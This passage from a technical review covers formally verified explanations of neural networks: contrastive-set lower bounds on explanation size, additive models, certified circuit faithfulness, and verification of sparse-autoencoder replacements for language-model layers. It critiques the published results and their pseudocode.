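| Merging, CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.001 | 449 → 308 after 1,000 s | 1,838 → 1,181 |
| FAME, MNIST (Boumazouza and colleagues) | small convolutional | 0.05 | 160 → 122 | 57 → 6 |
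| FAME, GTSRB | small convolutional | 0.01 | 338 → 322 | 185 → 7 |
| FaVeX, MNIST (Dolcetti and Urban) | 100 hidden neurons | 0.2 | 83 → 83 | 146 → 48 |
| FaVeX, GTSRB | 100 hidden neurons | 0.1 | 287 → 287 | 477 → 30 |
| FaVeX with unknowns, MNIST | about 230,000 relu units | 0.25 | 452 → 457 | 14,318 → 4,447 |

Comparisons between papers are unreliable because the networks, radii, verifiers and computers all differ. Even the figures for VeriX+ differ between the papers by Wu and colleagues and by Boumazouza and colleagues, although both use the same trained MNIST and GTSRB networks. The table shows that each method is faster than its own baseline, and that the networks are small. Explaining one image on the largest network takes more than an hour, and the explanations still keep 58 per cent of the pixels on average.

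### What a larger radius does

An explanation that is sufficient for a large radius is also sufficient for any smaller one. The smallest explanation can therefore only stay the same size or grow as the radius increases. Bassan and colleagues measured the effect of the radius on their MNIST network:

| Radius | Pixels kept | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.007 | 59 | 53 |
| 0.008 | 88 | 63 |
| 0.009 | 119 | 82 |
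| 0.010 | 153 | 95 |
| 0.011 | 187 | 102 |
| 0.012 | 219 | 110 |

Raising the radius by about 70 per cent made the explanations almost four times as large. Boumazouza and colleagues state that size is inversely related to the radius, but their reason, that larger radii loosen the bounds, implies the opposite. An explanation may therefore be short only because it was certified for a small radius.

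Some of these claims are very narrow. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a standard image file stores it in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. A radius of 0.01 lets each pixel change by at most two steps. The radius of 0.001 that Bassan and colleagues use for CIFAR-10 is smaller than one step, so the only standard image file in the domain is the original. They chose this radius because the network was not very robust. The certificate is valid, but it does not cover any other photograph.

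The right radius also depends on the network. Dolcetti and Urban use a radius of 0.25 for MNIST networks trained to withstand changes of 0.2. A much smaller radius might give an empty explanation for these networks.

### Networks that are easier to explain

Training a network on images altered to fool it can shorten its explanations. When Wu and colleagues did this with an MNIST network, the average explanation of a correct prediction fell from 177 pixels to 128. The share of correctly classified images that needed no fixed pixels rose from 4 to 52 per cent.

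A more drastic option is to choose an architecture in which the smallest explanation is easy to find. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study networks that give each feature its own small network and add up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n).$$

With two classes, the model predicts class 1 if this sum is at least 0. Suppose the sum is 1.05 and there are five features, which can lower it by at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively when varied within the radius. The features don't interact, so the largest drop from varying several of them is the total of their separate drops. Freeing the first three lowers the sum by at most 0.6, but also freeing the fourth could lower it by 1.1, which would make it negative and change the prediction. The smallest explanation therefore has two features. Trying the features in the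 opposite order frees those with drops of 0.9 and 0.1 and keeps the other three, which is a subset-minimal explanation but not the smallest.

This works in general because replacing a fixed feature with one that has a larger drop never makes an explanation insufficient. The verifier narrows the bounds on each drop only until it can rank the features, and these queries take little compute because each involves a network with only one input. A binary search then finds how many features can be free, using about five queries to the whole model for 30 features. The printed pseudocode for this search fixes the features with the smallest drops when it should free them, so an implementation has to swap the two groups.

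Bassan and colleagues compare this algorithm with the ordinary deletion procedure, ordered by sensitivity, on three tables of medical and financial data:

| Dataset | Features kept, deletion → new algorithm | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 16.3 → 4.0 | 637 → 36 |
| CREDIT | 3.8 → 3.8 | 408 → 133 |
| FICO HELOC | 9.5 → 5.6 | 250 → 318 |

The new algorithm is slower on FICO HELOC, but it guarantees the smallest explanation instead of a subset-minimal one. On CREDIT, the sensitivity order was already close to the best possible.

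People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's contribution at sampled points, which can miss a narrow dip between two samples. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, the search took 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31 per cent of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC.

This architecture can't represent interactions between features. For example, no additive model of this kind can compute $x_1\oplus x_2$, because the effect of changing one feature depends on the other. Where such interactions matter, a user has to choose between a less accurate model with a provably smallest explanation and a more accurate one whose explanations may be far from minimal.

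## Bounding how far an explanation is from the smallest one

Freeing features one at a time can produce an explanation several times larger than the smallest one. A lower bound on the size of every valid explanation of the prediction shows how much larger it could be. No fast method can guarantee a good ratio between the two sizes in advance, but a lower bound can often be found for a particular input. Contrastive sets provide this bound. One counterexample is enough to prove that a set is contrastive, and anyone can check it by running the network once.

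### Every explanation must hit every contrastive set

Suppose a set $S$ shares no feature with a contrastive set $C$. Changing only the features in $C$ can flip the prediction, so fixing every feature outside $C$ does not guarantee the prediction. $S$ contains only features outside $C$, so by monotonicity fixing $S$ does not guarantee it either. Every sufficient reason therefore contains at least one feature from every contrastive set.

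A *hitting set* for a collection of sets contains at least one element of each. Every sufficient reason is a hitting set for the contrastive sets found so far, so it has at least as many features as their smallest hitting set. This bound is exact if the collection includes every contrastive set, because any set that is not sufficient leaves out all the features of some contrastive set. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that the subset-minimal sufficient reasons are the minimal hitting sets of the subset-minimal contrastive sets, and vice versa, using a theorem from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems.

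For example, suppose a network has seven features and a search has found the contrastive sets $\{1\}$, $\{4\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{5,6\}$. No feature belongs to two of them, so every explanation has at least four features. If a verifier has proved that $\{1,2,4,5,7\}$ is sufficient, that explanation is at most $5/4 = 1.25$ times the size of the smallest explanation.

The search can continue until it finds a smallest explanation. The set $\{1,2,4,5\}$ hits all four contrastive sets, so we use the verifier to check whether it is sufficient. If it is, no smaller explanation exists. If it is not, the counterexample changes only features 3, 6 and 7, which gives a new contrastive set $\{3,6,7\}$. The next candidate might be $\{1,2,4,6\}$, which hits all five sets. The first candidate found to be sufficient is a smallest explanation.

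Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard, although *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that modern optimisation solvers can do it in practice, often faster than a direct search for the smallest explanation. The number of contrastive sets can also grow exponentially. For decision trees, however, an algorithm in *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) lists all subset-minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time, so only the hitting-set step is hard.

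The lower bound holds only if the counterexamples are real. If the one for $\{4\}$ came from a simplified version of the network and was never checked on the original, that set has to be dropped, which lowers the bound to 3 and raises the ratio to about 1.67. A query that ends in "unknown" doesn't contribute to the bound either. The counterexamples must also lie in the explanation's domain. One found within a radius of 0.05 is valid for an explanation certified at 0.1, but one that needs a change of 0.1 can't be used for an explanation certified at 0.05.

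### Working from both ends

Bassan and Katz (2022), in *Towards Formal XAI*, run two searches in parallel to bound the size of the smallest explanation. One lowers the upper bound by freeing features one at a time, starting with those that the LIME heuristic rates as least important. The other raises the lower bound by looking for small contrastive sets. It first tests each feature alone. Any feature that can flip the prediction by itself must be in every explanation, so each one adds 1 to the bound. The search then tests pairs of the remaining features and adds the size of a smallest hitting set for the contrastive pairs.

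These queries are relatively easy for the verifier because almost every feature is fixed. But an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million triples, so Bassan and Katz stop at pairs.

The first search also uses what the second one finds. It keeps every feature that can flip the prediction alone, without testing that feature, and when it frees one member of a contrastive pair, it keeps the other. After each counterexample, it sets the free features to their values in the counterexample and looks for other features that flip the prediction when changed alone. The printed pseudocode leaves each tested feature at its changed value, so every remaining feature would pass. An implementation has to restore the feature's previous value before testing the next one.

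The experiments used two small networks, each with hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons. One classified MNIST digits and the other clothing from Fashion-MNIST. Each run had an hour on one processor core. Bassan and Katz also tried explanations made of whole patches of neighbouring pixels, which reduce the number of queries.

| Images and units | Runs finished | Average seconds | Ratio to smallest pixel explanation |
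|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels | 16% | 3,265 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, patches | 100% | 115 | 5.13 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 100% | 141 | 1.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, patches | 100% | 120 | 1.62 |

The main text gives 1.19 instead of 1.23 for Fashion-MNIST pixels. An unfinished run still yields a ratio because its current set of fixed pixels is sufficient. Patch explanations have lower ratios when compared with the smallest explanation made of patches: 1.49 for MNIST and 1.15 for Fashion-MNIST.

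All these ratios may be too low. To hit the contrastive pairs, Bassan and Katz use a fast approximation that repeatedly picks a pair not yet hit and adds both of its features. Half the size of its answer is a lower bound, because the pairs it picks never overlap and each needs its own feature. The full size is not a lower bound, since for the single pair $\{1,2\}$ the approximation returns two features when one is enough. Bassan and Katz do not mention halving the size. If they used the full size, the ratio they can prove for MNIST could be as high as 3.2.

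Their formula for extending the bound to larger sets is also wrong, because it adds up the sizes of separate hitting sets for the pairs, the triples and so on. For the contrastive sets $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$ it gives 2, although feature 1 alone hits both. A valid bound needs one hitting set for the whole collection.

### When every contrastive set is large

Bassan and Katz chose conditions in which small contrastive sets are common. They let free pixels take any value, and they explained the 100 images in each dataset that the network classified with the least confidence. When each pixel can change by only 0.01, there may be no pixel or pair of pixels that can flip a confident prediction.

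In a network where each of 784 pixels can lower the predicted class's lead by 1 and the lead is 100, at most 100 pixels can vary without changing the prediction, so the smallest explanation has 684 pixels. The contrastive sets are exactly the sets of 101 or more pixels. At most seven of them can be disjoint, which proves only that an explanation has at least seven pixels. A user who had found a smallest explanation could therefore conclude only that it was at most 98 times the smallest size.

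Adding overlapping contrastive sets raises the lower bound, but slowly. If every set contains at least half of the pixels, some pixel belongs to at least half of the sets. Choosing it leaves at most half of them to hit, and the same holds at each later step. Ten pixels are therefore enough to hit a thousand sets, and 20 are enough to hit a million, so the lower bounds from these sets can't exceed 10 and 20.

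The counterexamples found while freeing features tend to be unhelpful in this way, because each may change every feature freed so far. If they all change the first feature freed, that feature alone hits every set, and the whole run proves a lower bound of only 1. One can shrink a set by restoring features to their original values as long as the prediction stays flipped, but never below the smallest number of changes that flips it.

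De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tested FaVeX on a network with about 230,000 ReLU units. The ordinary procedure found no counterexamples on that network, so it gave no lower bound. Their version that leaves unknown features free did find counterexamples on MNIST, but its queries vary every unknown pixel along with all those already proved safe to free, so a counterexample may change many pixels at once. Those counterexamples help show which pixels matter but are unlikely to prove much about the size of the smallest explanation.

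### Lower bounds for additive networks

In the 784-pixel example, simple arithmetic gives the answer that listing contrastive sets does not. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, use this idea for networks that add up the outputs of small networks, each with access to only a few features:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T).$$

Here $T$ is a group of features, and the sign of $F(x)$ decides the class. The additive networks described earlier are the case where every group has one feature. For each group and each choice of free features in it, a verifier computes lower and upper bounds on how much the group can reduce the lead $|F(x)|$.

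An optimisation solver then uses the upper limits to find the smallest explanation that is certain to be valid, and the lower limits to find a size below which no explanation can be valid. Suppose the lead is 1.1 and three features in separate groups can lower it by 0.2 to 0.4, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7 respectively. In the worst case, freeing all three would lower the lead by 1.6, so only two can be free. In the best case, freeing all three would lower it by only 1.0, so all three can be free. The smallest explanation therefore has either one feature or none. If the verifier raises the third lower limit to 0.65, the best-case total becomes 1.15, which exceeds the lead, so at least one feature must stay fixed. The one-feature explanation found with the upper limits is therefore a smallest one, even though none of the three drops is known exactly.

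Adding up the drops is too cautious when groups share features. In an example from Refaeli and colleagues, $x_2$ belongs to two groups. At $x_2=0$ the groups contribute $-2$ and $3$, and at $x_2=1$ they contribute $3$ and $-2$. The total is always 1, so $x_2$ can vary. But the separate worst cases add up to $-4$, as if $x_2$ could be 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The method would therefore keep $x_2$ fixed or fix other features instead.

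The result is still a sufficient reason, but it is the smallest only under this stricter test, and the matching lower bound does not apply to ordinary explanations. On two datasets with eight features, where Refaeli and colleagues could try every subset, explanations found with the stricter test averaged 0.82 and 1.57 features, compared with 0.62 and 1.26 for exhaustive search.

Merging groups that share features removes this problem. The merged groups don't overlap, so their worst cases can all happen at once and the bounds apply to ordinary sufficient reasons. Refaeli and colleagues state this result for several ways of measuring the perturbation radius, but it holds only if each feature has its own limit, as in their experiments. If the limit is on the total change instead, using some of it in one group leaves less for the others.

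Merging $s$ features into one group requires bounds for $2^s-1$ combinations of free features, so Refaeli and colleagues trained networks whose merged groups stay small. The table compares the smallest explanations with those from ordinary deletion, using whichever of two feature orders gave the smaller average.

| Dataset | Features | Smallest explanation | Deletion | Seconds, smallest / deletion |
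|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 50 / 10 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 40 / 168 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 183 / 921 |
| German Credit | 20 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 216 / 1,620 |
| HELOC | 22 | 4.6 | 12.1 | 710 / 2,991 |

On HELOC, a set of credit records, deletion kept 2.6 times as many features as necessary. The time limit probably explains part of that gap. Deletion runs took almost 3,000 seconds on average, which suggests that many reached the one-hour limit before testing every feature.

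Larger groups quickly require too much computation. On a bike-rental dataset, allowing interactions among four features instead of two raised accuracy from 91.6 to 93.0 per cent, but only 32 per cent of the inputs then received a usable explanation within an hour. Refaeli and colleagues also state that without a limit on the merged groups, finding the smallest explanation is $\Sigma_2^p$-hard even if each original group has a bounded size. Their printed proof requires every term of a formula to be short and one term to contain all the variables, so it covers only formulas with a few variables. Writing the long term as a sum of single-feature parts appears to repair the proof.

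In the same experiments, the exact hitting-set search often failed to finish when it treated the model as an ordinary network. On the two datasets with 8 features, it finished on all 4,128 inputs of California Housing but only 72 of 154 in a diabetes dataset. It finished on 8 of 61 inputs for Heart Disease and 23 of 200 for German Credit. Even on California Housing, it took a median of 325 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for trying subsets in order of size, which is fast here because eight features have only 256 subsets.

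Both searches should find the smallest explanation, but the explanations they return for California Housing average 1.17 and 1.26 features, so at least one search must sometimes miss it. An incomplete verifier could be the cause, since a search that rejects every set it can't prove sufficient may reject the smallest explanation.

### Distance to a subset-minimal explanation

For FAME, Boumazouza and colleagues instead measure how many of an explanation's pixels a complete verifier could still remove. Some pixels may be unnecessary because FAME's explanations are minimal only relative to its linear bounds.

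An *adversarial attack*, a fast search for inputs that change a prediction, can give an initial bound on the distance to the smallest explanation. For each pixel in the explanation, the attack searches for a counterexample by varying that pixel and all the free ones. If it finds one, the pixel has to stay, because the test is monotone. The number of pixels with no counterexample found is the worst-case distance, the most that could still be removed. VeriX+ can then test those pixels with a complete verifier.

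| Network | Pixels in FAME's explanation | Worst-case distance | Removed by VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 225.1 | 44.2 | 0.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 122.1 | 104.1 | 8.6 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 332.7 | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 322.4 | 219.6 | 0.0 |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe the worst-case figures for MNIST as the average distance to minimality, but the actual distances, given in the last column, are much smaller. On the convolutional GTSRB network, the attack did not establish whether 220 of the 322 pixels were necessary. VeriX+ ran for about two more minutes per image and removed none of them. The large figure is therefore due more to a weak attack, which used a single gradient step, than to a poor explanation. A user could not know this without the VeriX+ step.

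Neither figure measures the distance to the smallest explanation, because both cover only subsets of FAME's set. On the fully connected GTSRB network, removing all 11.9 doubtful pixels would still leave about 321, more than the average of 313 that VeriX+ reached from the whole image. The published averages for this network need some caution, because they include 243 pixels for FAME after a single round, which can't be right for the same images if further rounds only free more pixels.

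A similar attack that changed only one or two pixels of the original input could help bound the size of the smallest explanation. Each success would give a small contrastive set without a verifier.

### Tests that are not monotone

The hitting-set bound can be false for explanations that only have to preserve a prediction with a given probability. In the four-feature function of Marques-Silva and Huang at $(0,0,0,0)$, with a threshold of 0.8, holding no features is enough but holding feature 1 is not. By analogy with the earlier argument, $\{2,3,4\}$ would be a contrastive set, so every explanation would need at least one of its features. The lower bound would then be 1, although the smallest explanation is the empty set.

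The averaged explanations in Bassan and colleagues' work on datasets do not have this problem, because their value functions are monotone. There, a set of features is contrastive if fixing all the other features leaves the value below the threshold, and the hitting-set argument applies unchanged. Circuit faithfulness is not monotone, so a lower bound on a circuit's size requires sets of components whose removal breaks the circuit regardless of what else is removed.

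## Proving that a circuit matches the whole network

Researchers usually test a circuit on a list of inputs, replacing the activations outside the circuit with those from a reference run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to prove that the circuit matches the network across a continuous domain of inputs. Their proofs of faithfulness are sound but cover only small networks. Their guarantees about circuit size are weaker because they depend on a condition that networks with several layers almost never meet.

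### Varying the input or the patched values

A circuit is *input-robust* if its output stays within the tolerance $\delta$ of the network's output for every input in a continuous set $Z$, while the patched values stay fixed, usually at zero. The set $Z$ consists of small neighbourhoods around a few chosen inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$.

Testing a circuit on samples can miss errors that a proof over a whole range of inputs would catch. For example, take a network with one input $x$ and three units, $v_1=v_2=\mathrm{relu}(x)$ and $v_3=x$, whose output is $v_1-v_2+v_3=x$. With $v_2$ patched to zero, the circuit $\{v_1,v_3\}$ outputs $2x$ for inputs between 0 and 1. A test at $x=0$ alone finds no error. The circuit is within 0.1 of the network for all inputs from 0 to 0.1, but for inputs up to 1 it can be off by 1.

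A *patching-robust* circuit has to withstand changes in the patched values instead. The inputs $x_1,\dots,x_k$ stay fixed, and the missing components take any activations that the whole network produces on some input in $Z$:

$$\| f_C(x_j \mid \bar C = h_{\bar C}(z)) - f_G(x_j)\| \le \delta\quad\text{for every } x_j \text{ and every } z\in Z,$$

where $h_{\bar C}(z)$ stands for the activations of the components outside $C$ when the network runs on $z$. This answers a common objection to patching with zeros, which is that the network may never produce those values itself. In the three-unit network, the circuit $\{v_3\}$ passes with no error at all, because $v_1$ and $v_2$ come from the same run and cancel.

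### Joining the circuit to the network

A verifier normally takes one network and one set of inputs, but these claims compare two calculations. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the two into a single network. For input-robustness, they put a copy of the circuit next to the whole network and feed both the same input. The joined network outputs both sets of scores, and the verifier tries to prove that the two sets never differ by more than $\delta$.

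For patching-robustness, the circuit receives the fixed input $x_j$ while the whole network receives any $z$ in $Z$. Extra connections copy the activations of the missing components from the network into the circuit. The verifier then compares the circuit's scores with the network's scores on $x_j$, which are known in advance. To test both kinds of robustness together, the network and the circuit both receive $z$, while a second copy of the network receives another input $z'$ and supplies the patched values.

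Verifying the joined network is still hard. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a tolerance of each other is coNP-complete. The verifier's bounds also tend to be loose, because it approximates each half separately and the errors add up. Suppose a neuron in the network receives $t$, which lies between $-1$ and $1$, and its copy in the circuit receives $t+0.1$. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.1. But if the verifier encloses each ReLU between its own pair of straight lines, the smallest bound it can prove on the difference is 0.55.

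Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, avoid much of this loss by bounding the difference between the two networks directly at each layer. On pruned networks that classify particle jets, their tool had a median speed-up of more than 300 times over α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Hadad and colleagues use, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound. The gain might be smaller for circuits, because tracking differences works best when the two networks have similar weights, and a circuit may leave out half of the components.

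The guarantee also depends on which scores the verifier compares. In their main experiments on classifiers, Hadad and colleagues compare only the score of the correct class. Suppose the correct digit is 7, and the network gives it a score of 9 and the runner-up a score of 6, while the circuit gives them 7.5 and 12. With a tolerance of 2, the circuit passes because its score for 7 is off by only 1.5, even though it predicts a different digit. Limiting the difference in every score would still not guarantee the same prediction. Teuber and colleagues note that two networks can have different top classes even when their scores are within a tolerance of each other.

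### Circuits found from three images

The search for a circuit uses the same deletion procedure as for input features, but goes through the network's components from the last layer to the first. Hadad and colleagues compare two versions. At every step, the certified version uses the verifier to check the whole neighbourhood, with a limit of 45 seconds per query. The sampling version only runs the circuit on the images themselves.

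The experiments used four small networks. In the MNIST network, which is fully connected, the components are its 34 neurons. In the others, they are convolutional filters, each of which looks for one pattern across the image: 72 for CIFAR-10, 48 for GTSRB and 8 for TaxiNet. TaxiNet estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a picture of the runway. Each circuit had to explain a batch of three images, all from the same class in the case of the classifiers. There were 129 batches for GTSRB and 100 for each of the other networks.

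| Dataset | Radius | Tolerance | Components kept, sampled → certified | Sampled circuits that hold | Seconds, sampled → certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.0 | 16.5 → 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 → 2,971 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 2.0 | 12.6 → 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 → 612 |
| GTSRB | 0.001 | 5.0 | 28.9 → 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 → 991 |
| TaxiNet | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 → 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 → 180 |

The fourth and last columns show averages. The percentages exclude batches where the verifier could not determine whether the sampled circuit holds, which made up at most 5 per cent of the batches on any dataset.

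All of the certified circuits hold over the whole neighbourhood by construction, because the certified search removes a component only if the remaining circuit passes the same test that Hadad and colleagues use for the final score. The informative figures are the failure rates of the sampled circuits, which show that agreement on three images is poor evidence of agreement on nearby images. The GTSRB radius, measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is less than one step in a standard image file, yet 72 per cent of the sampled circuits exceed the tolerance somewhere within it.

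This is probably partly because the search keeps deleting components as long as the error on the three images stays below the limit. It therefore tends to stop at a circuit whose error is close to the limit, and a tiny change to the input can then push the error over it. The test counts a circuit as a failure whether its error reaches 2.01 or 20, so the table doesn't show how badly the sampled circuits fail.

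A stronger sampling baseline would search with a stricter tolerance than the final test, or check some adversarial inputs during the search. Hadad and colleagues tried neither, so the experiment doesn't show that a circuit has to come from a certified search to be robust. Sampled circuits that pass the final check have the same guarantee as certified ones. On CIFAR-10, nearly half of the sampled circuits that the verifier could settle passed, and the sampling search took less than a second, compared with 50 minutes for the certified search. A sensible user would therefore find a circuit by sampling, verify it once, and start the certified search only if that circuit fails.

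The claim that certified circuits are similar in size to sampled ones also depends on the settings. On MNIST, Hadad and colleagues tried another criterion, which requires the circuit to keep at least half of the predicted class's original lead over the runner-up. Seventy-three per cent of the sampled circuits met it, with an average of 5.2 neurons, while the certified circuits averaged 12.0.

The radius matters too, as the results for MNIST with the original criterion show:

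| Radius | Sampled circuits that hold | Neurons in certified circuit | Seconds for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 | 677 |
| 0.009 | 25.3% | 15.8 | 664 |
| 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| 0.050 | 0.0% | 28.8 | 1,700 |

The last row also shows a weakness of the verifier. Ten of the 34 neurons produce the scores of the ten digits, and only the correct digit's score counts. Removing the other nine does not affect the result, so a search with a complete verifier and unlimited time would never keep more than 25 neurons. The average of 28.8 means that some circuits still contain some of these nine. The search tries to remove them first, when the circuit still calculates the correct digit's score exactly as the network does, so in some runs the verifier failed to prove that two identical calculations agree to within 2.

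### Patched values from similar images

Hadad and colleagues compared three searches for patching-robust circuits. Two test the circuit only on the original images, one with zeros in place of the missing components and the other with average activations from 100 training images. The third certifies the circuit for all activations that the network can produce within the radius.

| Dataset | Radius | Tolerance | Components kept, zeros / averages / certified | Circuits that hold, zeros / averages | Seconds, certified |
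|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.1 / 64.1 / 65.6 | 46.4% / 33.3% | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 20.0 / 19.2 / 17.0 | 58.0% / 55.7% | 715 |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2.0 | 32.6 / 33.4 / 34.3 | 38.0% / 40.5% | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.8 / 5.4 / 5.4 | 57.1% / 63.3% | 176 |

The CIFAR-10 percentages are uncertain because they leave out the 31 of 100 batches on which a final check timed out. In 32 of the other 69 batches, the circuit held when the filters outside it were set to zero, so the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 32 to 63 per cent. The circuits also explain little, since they keep about 65 of the 72 filters.

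On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others. This results from the source of the patched values and isn't a separate advantage. When the radius is tiny, the patched activations come from an image almost identical to the one the circuit is running on, so they are nearly the same as the values the missing components would have produced. At a radius of zero, the empty circuit would reproduce the output perfectly. The average certified circuit grows with the radius, from 11.3 neurons at 0.005 to 17.0 at 0.01 and 23.2 at 0.05.

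A small patching-robust circuit therefore shows that the rest of the network can stay frozen near its usual values, but it is weak evidence that the rest is irrelevant. To find which components carry the information, researchers normally patch in activations from an input on which the behaviour should differ, such as a corrupted version of the original. Certifying a circuit under this kind of patching would require a domain around the corrupted inputs. The definition allows such a domain, but the experiments don't test one, and the larger differences in activations would probably produce larger circuits.

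### When adding a component can do no harm

When the patched values are zeros, the test for circuits is not monotone, so deletion can miss a much smaller circuit. In the three-unit network, deletion returns all three units, although $\{v_3\}$ is enough.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test combining the two kinds of robustness can be monotone. The combined test requires

$$\| f_C(z \mid \bar C = h_{\bar C}(z')) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z \text{ and } z'\in Z'.$$

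The theorem requires the patching domain $Z'$ to contain the input domain $Z$, which is easy to arrange. It also requires the activations that the network can produce on $Z'$ to be *closed under concatenation*. This means that if one input produces certain values in one group of components, and another input produces certain values in a different group, then some single input in $Z'$ produces both.

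Under these conditions, adding a component $c$ to a circuit that passes gives a larger circuit that also passes. The addition replaces $c$'s patched value from $z'$ with its value on $z$. Because $Z'$ contains $Z$, patching could also have supplied that value, and closure guarantees that patching could have supplied it together with the other values from $z'$. Every output of the larger circuit is therefore also an output of the smaller circuit under some permitted patch, and so is within the tolerance. One pass of deletion then gives a subset-minimal circuit.

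Without closure, the argument fails even for the three-unit network. Let $Z$ and $Z'$ both contain all numbers from 0 to 1. The circuit $\{v_3\}$ passes with no error, because the patched values of $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel. But $\{v_1,v_3\}$ outputs $2z-z'$, which can differ from $z$ by as much as 1. Closure does not hold here because $v_1$ and $v_2$ are always equal, so no input gives 0.2 for one and 0.7 for the other.

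In a network with several layers, the closure condition is almost impossible to meet. It requires that any first-layer activations from one image can occur together with any second-layer activations from another. Because the first layer's activations fully determine the second's, this is possible only if the second layer has the same activations for every image in the domain. Everything after it, including the output, is then constant too, so even the empty circuit passes the test. If the components come from two or more successive hidden layers, the theorem covers only this trivial case. The MNIST network has two hidden layers and the other three networks have more. Hadad and colleagues do not report checking the condition on any of them.

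Interval bounds give a monotone test for networks of any depth. The bounds, computed from a domain that contains $Z$, give each component a range, and the test lets every missing component take any value in its range, independently of the others. A component's output stays within its range whatever values it receives from earlier layers, so adding the component to the circuit only rules out possibilities. Any circuit that passes this test also passes the combined test with the same domains.

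However, the new test is stricter. In the three-unit network, $v_1$ and $v_2$ no longer cancel when both are missing, so $\{v_3\}$ fails. For any tolerance below 1, only the whole network passes. A user may have to choose between a smaller circuit with no guarantee of minimality and a larger one that is provably subset-minimal under the stricter test.

### Blocking sets

Hadad and colleagues bound the size of the smallest faithful circuit using *blocking sets*, the counterpart of contrastive sets. A blocking set is a set of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The size of the smallest hitting set, which contains at least one component from each blocking set, is therefore a lower bound, as it is for features. If the test is monotone, it is easy to check whether a set is blocking by removing only its components from the whole network and seeing whether the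 result fails the test.

The search tests single components, then pairs, then triples, and skips any set that contains a known blocking set. After finishing each size, it computes a smallest hitting set for the known blocking sets and uses the verifier to check whether that hitting set is a faithful circuit. If it is, and the test is monotone, no smaller circuit exists. For 34 neurons there are up to 6,579 sets to test, compared with 34 queries for one pass of deletion and about six for the binary search that finds a quasi-minimal circuit. Tests of same-size sets are independent, so Hadad and colleagues divided them among 14 parallel processes.

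All three searches ran on 50 single MNIST images and used the combined test, with a radius of 0.01 for inputs and 0.012 for patched values. Binary search was the fastest but found larger circuits than deletion did. The search for blocking sets was the slowest. No circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some of the circuits from deletion matched it. The verifier also confirmed that some of the hitting sets were faithful.

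In one run, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues excluded because the test held vacuously. One would expect an empty circuit when the patched values come from almost the same image and the score barely changes within the radius. The run is an extreme case of the problem with small patching radii, so excluding it hides a weakness of the test.

The bounds are not proved, because this network doesn't meet the closure condition. Such a bound can be too high, as the three-unit network shows. Under the combined test, with a tolerance of 0.5 and both domains running from 0 to 1, removing any single unit from the whole network causes a failure. The search would therefore record three blocking sets and conclude that every circuit needs three units, although $\{v_3\}$ alone passes.

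Timeouts could cause a similar error, because Hadad and colleagues do not say how they treated queries that reached the 30-second limit. No circuit fell below its bound, which is mildly reassuring, but deletion explores only a few of the possible circuits. Using the stricter test with independent ranges and counting only real counterexamples would make the bounds valid for that test. The circuits that the verifier has confirmed are still faithful, and only the claims about how small a circuit can be are in doubt.

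### One layer of a language model at a time

None of these networks is a language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026) come closest in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they verify single layers of GPT-2 and other small language models. They study *replacement networks*, which are trained to imitate part of a model using units that are easier to interpret. Only a few of these units are active at once. Researchers train one common type, the sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the activations at some layer. They then describe the model's reasoning in terms of the active units, which makes sense only if the imitation is accurate.

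As with circuits, the check joins the original layer and its replacement and bounds the difference between their outputs. The domain is meant to cover versions of a sentence with some words replaced by synonyms. Ladner and Althoff enclose the activations that these versions produce at a given layer in a continuous set. They then look for the smallest bound on the difference that the verifier can prove, and use adversarial attacks to search for large differences within the set. The true maximum lies between the largest difference the attacks find and the proven bound.

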